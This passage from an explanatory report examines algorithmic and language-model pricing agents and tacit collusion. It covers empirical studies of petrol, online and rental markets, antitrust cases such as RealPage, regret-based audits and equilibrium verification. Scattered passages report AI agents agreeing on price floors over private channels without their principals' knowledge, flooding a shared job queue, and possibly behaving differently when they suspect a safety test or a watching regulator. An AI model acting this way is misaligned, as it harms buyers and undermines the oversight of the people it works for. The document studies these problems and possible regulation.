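The instructions in these experiments ask for profit and little else. A real company would probably add rules about the law, its reputation and its regular customers, or have an employee approve each change. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which the agent prepares price changes for an operator to confirm. Such additions could raise or lower prices. The results from Fish and colleagues and from GPT-5-mini show that a few words can change prices a lot, and nobody has tested the instructions that retailers use.

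Models may also recognise that they are in a simulation. Lee's prompt identified each agent's firm only by a letter and numbered the rounds, so it resembled a textbook exercise more than a shop. An agent that takes the market for a game might collude more freely than it would with real customers, while one that suspects a safety test might collude less. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs believes that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business equally well.

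## Has pricing software raised prices in real markets, and is that illegal?

Petrol stations, landlords and online shops began using software to set prices years before language models could do so, which lets economists study its effect on real prices. Several studies find that prices rose, though none involves language model agents. The results are hard to interpret because firms rarely say which software they use or when they started using it, and software that merely forecasts demand better can also raise prices.

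### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities as it happens. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected margins, the amount a station earns on each litre above the wholesale price.

The researchers had no list of stations that had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four measures for each station: how often it changed prices each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They then found the week in which each measure changed most abruptly. They counted a station as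 an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that brand headquarters often help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

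Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. The figures have changed with the method. The 2021 version by Assad and colleagues, which used three signs of adoption instead of four, found that margins rose by 9% on average, and by 38% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. Prices in those two-station markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

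Better forecasting is an unlikely cause, because a station without competitors would profit from it too. The timing also suggests learning. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, each station had become more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs also took a long time to learn to answer price cuts.

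A change in pricing policy at a brand's headquarters could produce the same abrupt changes as new software, and predicting a station's adoption from brand-wide adoption wouldn't filter it out. To explain the results, such a policy would have to raise margins only where every local competitor had changed too, which is possible but a narrower explanation. The data also don't show which vendor each station used. Two separate programs may have learned to stop undercutting each other, or one vendor may have set both prices, and the law treats those cases very differently.

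### Fast repricers and slow ones

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show how software can raise prices without collusion. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category, and inferred each retailer's pricing technology from when its prices changed. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one could change them daily, and two could change them only early on Sunday mornings. The fastest reacted quickly whenever a slower one changed its prices.

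A slow retailer knows that a fast rival will answer a price cut before the cut has won many customers, so it has less reason to cut. In the market from Wu and Zeevi's example, a seller's sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's. Two sellers that set prices at the same moment both charge 1.56 and earn 2.44. If a slow seller has to choose first and a fast one always gives its best response, the slow seller charges 1.63 and earns 2.45, while the fast one charges 1.58 and earns 2.48. Both sellers gain and buyers pay more, although neither seller is punishing or rewarding the other.

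The real prices fit this pattern. For the same products, the retailer that repriced daily charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly repricers charged about 30% more. But retailers also differ in delivery, reputation and how patient their customers are, any of which could explain the gaps. Brown and MacKay estimate that the technology raises average prices by 5%. They compared their model of the market with a simulated market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

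Their mechanism could also be at work in Germany. Two stations that automatically react to each other might keep prices high without having learned to punish price cuts.

### Repricing on Amazon

Sellers on Amazon often rent repricing tools that follow simple rules. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff used data from a company that supplies such a tool, and so did not have to guess which sellers had adopted it. Sellers that switched the tool on cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

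Most sellers began with a rule that slightly undercuts the cheapest competitor until the price reaches a minimum the seller has chosen. If two sellers use this rule, the price drops to the minimum. Repricing companies responded with *resetting*, which raises the price again once it hits the minimum. Suppose a seller resets from $20 to $30. A rival whose software is set to stay a cent below then moves up to $29.99, and the slow decline starts again. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted resetting, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. A 10% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would return prices to roughly their original level, although the two figures measure different events.

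Sellers may turn to resetting where competition is toughest, which would distort a simple comparison. Musolff instead compared scheduled resets that ran with ones that didn't because the company's system was too busy. Market prices were about 2% higher when a reset ran. Sellers with daily cycles mostly reset at around four in the morning, when a high price loses them few sales.

People chose these rules, and the software did no learning. Yet in Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Resetting was still rare in the data, so the model describes what could happen if more sellers adopt it.

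### American rents

Rental housing is the most disputed case, because many competing landlords buy their pricing software from the same company, RealPage. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) identified adopters of pricing software by hand, using archived industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of management companies. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software.

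The software made rents more responsive to market conditions. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used it charged less than similar buildings and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more vacancies.

Calder-Wang and Kim also looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. This suggests coordination, because software that only made rents more responsive to the market should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But rising costs shared by those buildings could also produce the pattern. So they estimated renters' demand in ten cities and found that joint profit maximisation by users of the same product fitted the data better than each landlord maximising its own profit. They found no sign of coordination between users of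 the two rival products, and the test was inconclusive for the period after RealPage bought its rival in December 2017.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the effect at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments and about $1.5 billion a year in total, although the monthly figure implies nearer $1.3 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated much more, $70 a month and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. RealPage complained to Axios, in *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024), that the economists had never contacted it. The monthly estimates differ by a factor of almost three, which suggests they depend heavily on the model of demand.

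Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, accept a small effect, about 1.5% of rent, and argue that it could not be much bigger. American apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026. If one landlord raises the rent, nearby buildings are too full to take many of the tenants who leave, so coordinating with those buildings would add little. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Landlords who know more about the market might also charge different rents without coordinating. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate that effect from collusion.

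### What the law punishes

American and European competition law punish agreements between competitors, but high prices are not an offence in themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal deal. Neither rule applies to a firm that watches its rivals and sets its prices alone. The EU's highest court held in 1975 that firms may adapt intelligently to what competitors do, and in 1993 the US Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

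Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software to do it. In 2015, a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. But Clark and Ershov point out that a firm can legally adopt pricing software on its own almost everywhere. If two German petrol stations bought different programs and both programs learned not to undercut each other, drivers would pay cartel prices and nobody would have broken the law.

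### Why RealPage was different

A shared vendor can connect competitors who never speak to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave it private information about their rents and leases, and that its software used this information to recommend rents to their competitors. A landlord acting alone would normally keep that information private. Sharing it with a company that advises competitors makes most sense if the landlord expects them to share theirs too, and a court can treat such mutual reliance as evidence of an agreement. The hub also solves the sellers' hardest problem, settling on one of many possible high prices without talking.

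The Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor.

| Practice | Proposed RealPage settlement |
|---|---|
| Using competitors' current private data to recommend a rent | Banned |
| Training the software on private lease data | Allowed once the data are 12 months old |
| Estimating local effects | Only for areas at least as large as a state |
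| Features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' rents | Remove or redesign |
| Using rents that landlords advertise publicly | Not restricted |

Landlords have settled separately. The *Final Judgment* (2026) against the property manager Greystar, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, bars the company from agreeing with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. It also bars Greystar from using commercial software if it is paid to accept the software's recommendations. A proposed decree with another landlord, Willow Bridge, would let the Justice Department inspect the code of that company's own pricing product.

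Renters brought their own case, and by November 2026 a federal court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate for 2019 held over the seven years they cover, the settlements equal about 4% of the extra rent. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, states that the court never decided who was right.

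No court has yet ruled that RealPage's software broke the law. The closest test so far involves hotels. In July 2026 a US appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that shared a pricing platform. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the court found it enough to allege that the hotels supplied current private data, knew their competitors did the same, and followed the recommendations at a very high rate. The ruling only lets the case proceed. A year earlier, another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Las Vegas hotels, but the plaintiffs had by then dropped the claim that the hotels conspired through the vendor.

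In September 2026, a Justice Department official advised companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go". Morrison Foerster also report that a group of states is still pursuing RealPage and three landlords.

It is uncertain whether the remedies will lower rents. One critic told Common Dreams that fixing prices from public data "is still price fixing", and the German stations, which could all see one another's prices, show that software can raise prices without private data. Doane and colleagues worry instead that the settlement will stop landlords from seeing when rivals have vacancies, information that would lead them to cut rents to compete.

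Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market where a settlement had taken detailed data on competitors' prices away from one firm. Competition then weakened and margins rose, because a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't follow their price cuts, and the rivals know it. The RealPage settlement instead cuts off all of RealPage's clients together, but it doesn't bind other vendors, so some landlords could end up better informed than others.

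### New statutes and the French opinion

California and New York have both passed laws restricting shared pricing algorithms. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry and covers pricing tools that use competitors' data and are shared by two or more firms. It forbids using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also helps lawsuits get past the first stage, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action. It does not cover a firm that runs its own algorithm and coerces nobody.

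New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It targets software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents to them, whether or not the information is public. It applies to the vendor and to landlords who knowingly or recklessly use the software. RealPage is challenging the law on constitutional grounds.

Both laws assume a vendor that combines its clients' data. A company that supplies a general-purpose model may never do so, even if many competing sellers use its model. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in its advisory *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. It also noted that agents able to complete purchases were not yet available in France. If shops and shoppers come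 to rely on three suppliers, competitors' agents may reach similar prices because they run on the same model, as the agents that crowded onto one road did. The agents would not need to share private data, so the theory behind the RealPage case would not obviously apply.

### Should the law punish the result?

Long before pricing software existed, lawyers argued about whether competitors break the law by keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court would have nothing to forbid, since it can't order a firm to ignore its competitors when setting prices. Richard Posner answered in 1969 that competitors who knowingly keep prices high together have in effect agreed to do so, because each price rise is an offer that the others accept by matching it.

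Algorithms weaken Turner's argument. As Clark and Ershov note, a program's pricing strategy is in its code, whereas a person's is hidden, and a court could order a firm to remove a particular rule. MacKay and Weinstein, in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), want regulation to go beyond collusion, because one firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market. This happens in the example of the fast and slow sellers, who don't conspire.

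It is hard to decide which pricing rules to forbid. When German stations match a price cut immediately, it looks like punishment, but buyers also want competitors to match lower prices, so banning the practice could protect high prices. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), opposing a proposed ban in Portland, argued that enforcement should focus on explicit collusion rather than "the mere use of shared software".

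Judging firms by their prices has a further problem, which is that someone has to know the competitive price. For rents, careful economists disagree by a factor of almost three about how far software pushed prices above it. A landlord whose software raised rents in the recovery might have been coordinating, or might just have noticed sooner that demand was up, and that same software had cut rents in the recession. Liability for outcomes would fall on both landlords. Liability for pooling private data is easier to apply, and landlords can tell in advance whether they are doing it, but it misses everything that independent programs do by watching public prices. (Regulators could also test algorithms for collusive behaviour before firms use them.)

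### When no principal intended it

A company's agent may negotiate a price floor with a competitor's agent by message, as agents in several simulations did, without the company's knowledge or intent. That is a poor defence in Europe, where the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee working under the firm's control, so the firm is responsible for what it does. American law is less settled. A civil case depends on whether there was an agreement, and courts have not yet decided whether two programs can make one on behalf of people who didn't know. A criminal case would be harder still, because prosecutors must prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

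The software vendor is sometimes a better target for legal action than the firms that use its product. RealPage was the first defendant in its case, and Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that the law might need to cover third parties that supply IT expertise in cases of algorithmic collusion.

When agents reach high prices separately, without messages or shared data, nobody is legally liable, and buyers pay the higher prices. Holding a seller liable for carelessness would require that the seller could have foreseen the result, and Fish and colleagues' experiments suggest that a seller might not, even after asking the model. The company that built the model can run such experiments, but it doesn't choose the seller's instructions or know which competitors are using the same model.

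## What could be required of each agent on its own?

The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' market served their owners well and broke no law, but buyers still paid too much. One response is to specify more strictly how each agent must behave. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues that such a rule should be unilateral, meaning that any seller can comply whatever its rivals do. The rule also has to make prices competitive whenever every seller complies, and several natural unilateral rules fail to do this.

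### Maximise profit, and don't talk to rivals

Most pricing agents are already told to maximise their principal's profit. That instruction doesn't prevent high prices, because keeping prices high can be most profitable, as it was for Calvano and colleagues' programs.

A ban on communication would stop the most blatant cases, such as Anthropic's agents agreeing on price floors over a private channel. But the Q-learning programs and Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents kept prices high without exchanging a message, because they only needed to see each other's prices.

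A regulator could go further and forbid algorithms to pass each other any useful information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues against such a ban. An agent with no swap regret uses every pattern in past play that could raise its payoff. For example, if its rival tends to charge more on days when the agent does, the agent takes this into account when setting its price. The paper proves that for any such agent, and for a broad class of rivals that adjust gradually, there are games in which play always contains patterns worth using. A rule that allowed no such patterns would therefore ban some of the learners that price competitively.

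However, the theorem is about specially constructed games. The same paper cites proofs that some learning rules settle at a Nash equilibrium in Bertrand competition, where such patterns have no value. It also criticizes the California and New York laws, but those laws would not apply to two sellers running separate learning programs. The result is a good argument against a total ban on implicit signals but a weaker one against existing laws.

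### Do as well as any fixed price

A regulator could instead look at results and require a seller to have no external regret, meaning that no single fixed price would have earned it more over time.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, show how a seller can meet this requirement and still overcharge. In their example, two sellers offer different goods to one buyer at a time. A unit costs seller 1 0.10 and seller 2 0.20. Each buyer values each good at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices are too high. Competitive prices are about 0.50 for seller 1 and 0.55 for seller 2, but seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.50 or less, and charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

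Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 per buyer, of which 0.020 comes from the low-value buyers. Its best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so it has no external regret. Yet charging the other buyers 0.60 would have raised its profit on them from 0.158 to 0.171. The comparison with a fixed price misses this because a seller with one price for everybody loses the low-value buyers, so seller 1's gain from its private information offsets its loss from not competing.

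Private information isn't necessary. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply, one buyer arrives each round, and buyers pay up to $8. The sellers always charge the same price, on this schedule:

| Price both charge | Share of rounds | Each seller's average profit in those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1/8 | $4.00 |
| $4 | 1/8 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 1/4 | $1.00 |
| $1 | 1/2 | $0.50 |

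Buyers pay $2.50 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero, and each seller earns $1.25 a round. A seller that always charged just under $4 would win the buyer in a quarter of the rounds and earn just under $1 a round on average. Always charging just under $8, $2 or $1 would earn the same. No fixed price earns more than following the schedule, so the schedule is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each seller could use an algorithm that follows the schedule for as long as the rival does and switches to multiplicative weights if the rival departs. Such an algorithm has no external regret against any rival.

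*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) credits Nadav and Piliouras with showing in 2010 that Bertrand competition has high-price equilibria of this kind. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves the same for sellers of similar goods. Two sellers with no external regret can keep prices as high as they like if buyers must buy from one of them.

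These results describe what the requirement permits, and standard algorithms mostly behave better. In Nisan and Zerah's simulations of Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers using multiplicative weights settled at the competitive price. But such an algorithm responds to average past results, so it adjusts slowly when its rival changes, and a rival can exploit this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which a rival steers an algorithm of this kind into high prices for a large share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has external regret.

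### Leave no better replacement for any price

No swap regret is a stricter requirement, and the sellers on the shared schedule fail it badly. Each could have nearly doubled its profit by replacing $8 with $7.99, $4 with $3.99 and so on, because it would have won every buyer instead of half of them.

If every seller has no swap regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which in the standard pricing models always means prices close to the competitive level. Nisan and Zerah show that a weaker condition is enough. They call an agent *domination-avoiding* if it almost never takes an action when some other action would have earned more in nearly every round so far. All agents with no swap regret qualify, and so does multiplicative weights with a shrinking learning rate. When two domination-avoiding agents compete, the highest available price earns less than a slightly lower one whatever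 the rival charges, so both agents stop charging it. The next highest price is then eliminated for the same reason, and so on. Very low prices are eliminated in the same way, until only prices near the competitive one remain.

The requirement also rules out collusion sustained by the threat of punishment. Swap regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, which leaves out the price war that would follow a cut, so a seller that refrains from undercutting its rival builds up regret in every period. Nisan and Zerah point out that an agent able to give up profit now for more later therefore can't satisfy their condition, and they regard "sufficiently clever" agents as an open problem. Language model agents that write notes to themselves about avoiding price wars are agents of this kind.

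### One seller that doesn't comply

The guarantee holds only if every seller complies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a seller with no swap regret competing with a rival that ignores the first seller's behavior and draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round. The rival's best distribution puts a lot of weight on very high prices.

A version with a continuous range of prices shows why this works. Suppose goods cost the sellers nothing and buyers pay up to $1. The rival charges $1 in 37% of rounds and a lower price, never below 37 cents, in the rest. It picks these prices so that the chance of charging more than *q* dollars is 0.37/*q*, for any *q* between 0.37 and 1. Against this rival, the learner would sell in 74% of rounds at 50 cents and in 40% at 92 cents, earning about 37 cents a round either way. If the rival charges $1 slightly more often, the learner's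 best price is just under $1, so it learns to charge that. The rival undercuts it in the roughly 63% of rounds when it charges less than $1, and also earns about 37 cents a round. Buyers pay 74 cents on average, whereas two compliant sellers would have charged them almost nothing. The paper's calculations for up to 200 possible prices give the same figure, about 2/*e* of the monopoly price.

Neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm, and neither threatens the other, because the rival never reacts. Even if the rival just picks prices between zero and $1 uniformly at random, the learner settles on 50 cents and buyers pay 37.5 cents on average.

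This rival would break a rule that required every seller to have low regret, because its own regret is very high. If the learner's prices had stayed the same, the rival would have earned nearly $1 a round by always charging slightly less than the learner. In reality the learner would have cut its prices in response, so the rival fails the test even though it is doing the best it can for its owner.

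Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Aaron Roth, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Jason Hartline would allow only pricing algorithms with no swap regret. He concedes that this wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when the algorithms compete with people, but argues that collusion requires at least two parties, so a seller must always have a way to avoid it. His rule does give sellers a way to avoid colluding, but it doesn't protect buyers in a market where one shop still sets prices by hand.

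### Auditing a seller's records

Swap regret is a property of a seller's behavior, so an auditor can estimate it without reading the seller's code. Hartline and colleagues described such an audit in 2024.

1. For every round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave to each possible price, the price it drew and the resulting sales.
2. The auditor estimates what the other prices would have sold. If the algorithm drew a price that had a 5% chance and sold 0.3 units, the auditor counts 0.3/0.05 = 6 units for that price and zero for all others. Single rounds are wildly wrong, but the errors cancel out over many rounds.
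3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned most, and adds up the gains. The total is the swap regret, for an assumed cost per unit.
4. The auditor doesn't know the true cost. It repeats step 3 for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret it finds.
5. It adds a margin of error, which shrinks with more data and with more varied prices. The seller passes if the result is at most twice the tolerated regret.

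The seller has to try every price now and then, or its records show nothing about the alternatives. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

2 · ln(2*k*²/α) · (*k* *P*/*r*)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest of them, *r* the tolerated regret, π the lowest probability the seller gives any price and α the accepted chance of error. With 20 prices up to $1, a tolerance of 5 cents, an error rate of 5% and every price used at least 1% of the time, this comes to about 32 billion rounds, or a thousand years at one price a second. The seller would also be pricing at random a fifth of the time. The formula is a worst-case bound and estimates may be usable much sooner, but the researchers themselves recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

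The 2025 refinement no longer requires the seller to have used every price. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor makes the least favourable assumption the data allow, which is that sales would have matched those at the next lower price the seller did use. A shop that alternates between $2.99 and $3.49 would have to pass the audit on the assumption that $3.48 sells as well as $2.99, so wide gaps between prices make passing harder. Hartline and colleagues also show that if a seller's pricing changes slowly, the auditor can use the frequency of each price over a period in place of the recorded probabilities. This matters for language model agents, which usually output a single price without probabilities.

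Even with this refinement, a seller can pass the audit on a false cost, as the same paper shows. Two Q-learning sellers with true costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 a round at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, it fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if 0.30 counts as plausible, because 0.60 is the best reply to 0.65 for a seller whose cost is about 0.26. Seller 1 had not lied to anyone, since its algorithm had the true cost and found the high price by itself. The paper suggests investigating the industry to narrow the range of plausible costs, and adds that vendors of pricing tools could be required to log the costs that clients enter.

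Sellers can also hide collusion in the random variation of their prices. Real sellers misprice at random, so a usable audit has to tolerate some regret. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers sellers whose prices individually vary as much as in an honest market but move together. These sellers have no more regret than honest ones, and their regret falls as they coordinate more closely, so an audit that passes the honest market also passes them. Buyers who shop around would still pay more, because the lower of two prices is lower on average when the prices vary independently.

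### Warning the agent

Telling an agent not to collude takes much less work than auditing it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a prompt that warned agents that a regulator was monitoring the market. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same two sets of instructions. Garra also tried deducting a penalty from a seller's profits when prices stayed above the competitive level, and adding a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods.

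| Measure | Told not to undermine profitability | Told that undercutting raises sales | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

With the first set of instructions, the warning cut the overcharge from 57% to 24% of the gap between competitive and cartel prices, but six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The penalty cut it to 8%, even though the agents saw only their reduced profits and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Each figure comes from seven runs of one model, so the ranking is tentative. The penalty also requires someone to know the competitive price, and economists dispute what that price is for rents.

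In other studies, similar instructions have had a much larger effect, as with Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents, or none at all, as in *Institutional AI*. Warnings also have a weakness that better wording wouldn't fix, which is that the seller who writes the prompt gains from the high price.

### Giving weight to other people's welfare

The remaining option is to change what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) give each agent a mixed objective,

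*U* = (1 − λ) · own score + λ · average score of all agents,

where λ runs from 0 (only the agent's own principal counts) to 1 (only the group average counts).

They apply this to *n* agents that share a resource with a fixed capacity. An agent scores one point for each unit it uses. When total use exceeds capacity, every unit of excess costs the group β points, split equally among the agents. With five agents and β = 1.6, an extra unit in an overloaded system brings the agent 1 − 1.6/5 = 0.68 points and changes the group average by (1 − 1.6)/5 = −0.12. The agent stops wanting more when 0.68(1 − λ) − 0.12λ is zero or less, which means a λ of at least 0.85. The general threshold is

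λ\* = (*n* − β)/(*n* − 1).

With 100 agents and the same β, the threshold is 0.994, so in a large crowd each agent has to care almost only about the average. The same reasoning gives a threshold of two-thirds in Ana and Ben's queue.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the rule with five small open models. Overload fell most sharply near 0.85, as predicted, and when they raised β to 3 for one model, the drop moved to around the predicted 0.5. But the models only proposed candidate requests, and a formula that already contained the capacity and the penalty scored them and chose among them. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of whether a language model can judge how its actions affect strangers. The researchers acknowledge that a noisy or delayed estimate of the group's welfare could weaken the effect, and that they assume identical agents.

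The method can do harm when agents set prices, because "all agents" then means all sellers. In Wu and Zeevi's market, where competing sellers charge 1.56 and a cartel charges 2.08, two agents that both have a λ of 0.85 charge 1.92. At a λ of 1 they act as a perfect cartel just by counting each other's profits. The objective helps buyers only if it also counts their interests, and a seller's agent would then be working partly for the buyers.

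### What restraint costs the principal

Suppose one seller's agent in that market counts a dollar of benefit to buyers as equal to 50 cents for its own principal, while the rival's agent maximizes only profit. The restrained agent charges 1.03 and its rival 1.46. Buyers gain, but the restrained agent's seller earns 14% less profit, 2.11 instead of 2.44, and would recover the loss by switching to an ordinary pricing tool. Willis and colleagues' simulated users mostly abandoned cooperative assistants for the same reason.

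A ban on swap regret is easier on the principal. A compliant seller already earns as much as it can given what its rivals charge, and in the example with the random rival it earned as much as the rival did. It does give up the chance of a tacit understanding. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each seller earns about 0.32 a period when both charge 1.78, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. Those higher profits are legal today, so an agent that passes them up serves its principal less well than it could. But the principal loses only the extra that buyers were paying, and few people would say that a loyal employee has a duty to obtain that for an employer.

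A λ of 0.85 is harder to reconcile with loyalty. In the five-agent example, each unit that one agent gives up costs its own client 0.68 points and gives each of the other four clients 0.32. If all five agents give up a unit, every client gains 0.6. A client therefore has good reason to accept the rule only if it also binds the other four agents. A company whose model runs all five agents could impose the rule on all of them, but a company whose model runs only one would be selling its customer a worse assistant if it imposed the rule.

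## Can a system be checked in advance for harmful equilibria?

An auditor who tests Ana's and Ben's agents one at a time cannot find the harmful equilibrium between them, because it exists only when both agents run together. Engineers can check a whole system before anyone uses it by a method called *model checking*. They describe the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and a program examines every possible run for violations of a specification. Makers of hardware and embedded control systems use model checking routinely.

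A check that covers every possible run of a multi-agent system can be too strict. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) compares a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift should reach every requested floor even if a child keeps pressing button 1. But if the car had to keep its passenger safe even when all other drivers were conspiring to kill that person, its best strategy would be to stay in a garage.

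*Rational verification* instead covers only the runs that can occur when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. It needs a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a property that the whole system should have. An analyst can then ask whether the property holds in at least one equilibrium, and whether it holds in all of them. Both answers are yes or no, whereas the price of stability and the price of anarchy measure how much the system loses in its best and worst equilibrium, respectively.

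### Always, eventually, again and again

Researchers usually write the goals and properties in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language for statements about how a run unfolds over time.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Always | The robots are always in different places |
| F | Eventually | The parcel arrives at some point |
| GF | Again and again, without end | The server keeps accepting Ana's jobs |
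| U | Until | The gate stays shut until the train has passed |

"Eventually" sets no deadline, and "again and again" sets no minimum frequency, so a server that accepted one of Ana's jobs every century would satisfy the third example. Where speed matters, researchers can instead give each agent a payoff in every state and assume that the agent maximises its long-run average payoff.

### Two agents and a server

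Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents share a server, and each agent either polls politely or floods the server in each round. If both poll politely, the server accepts a job from each. If only one floods, the server accepts only that agent's job. If both flood, it accepts nothing. Each agent's goal is for the server to accept its jobs again and again. The property to check is that the server keeps accepting jobs from at least one agent.

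| What the agents do for ever | Who achieves their goal | Does the server keep accepting jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Both poll politely | Both | Yes |
| Only Ana's agent floods | Ana's agent | Yes |
| Only Ben's agent floods | Ben's agent | Yes |
| Both flood | Neither | No |

All four rows are equilibria. When both agents flood, an agent that switched to polite polling would still get nothing, because the other agent's flood would shut it out. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue may have been in a similar position. The property therefore holds in some equilibria but not all. If the property were that the server keeps accepting jobs from both clients, only the first row would satisfy it.

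Now suppose the server drops floods and always accepts polite requests. Each agent can then achieve its goal by polling politely, whatever the other does, so the server keeps accepting jobs from both in every equilibrium. Agents may still flood occasionally, because they lose nothing by it as long as they keep polling politely, so the property "nobody ever floods" fails in some equilibria.

### How a program finds the bad equilibrium

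Checking larger systems requires software. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. EVE uses a four-step procedure that reduces the problem to *parity games*, a well-studied kind of two-player game on a graph of numbered states. One player wins if the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd.

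1. Turn each agent's goal into a small machine that tracks the run, and combine these machines with the model of the system. Each goal becomes an even-number condition of the kind used in parity games.
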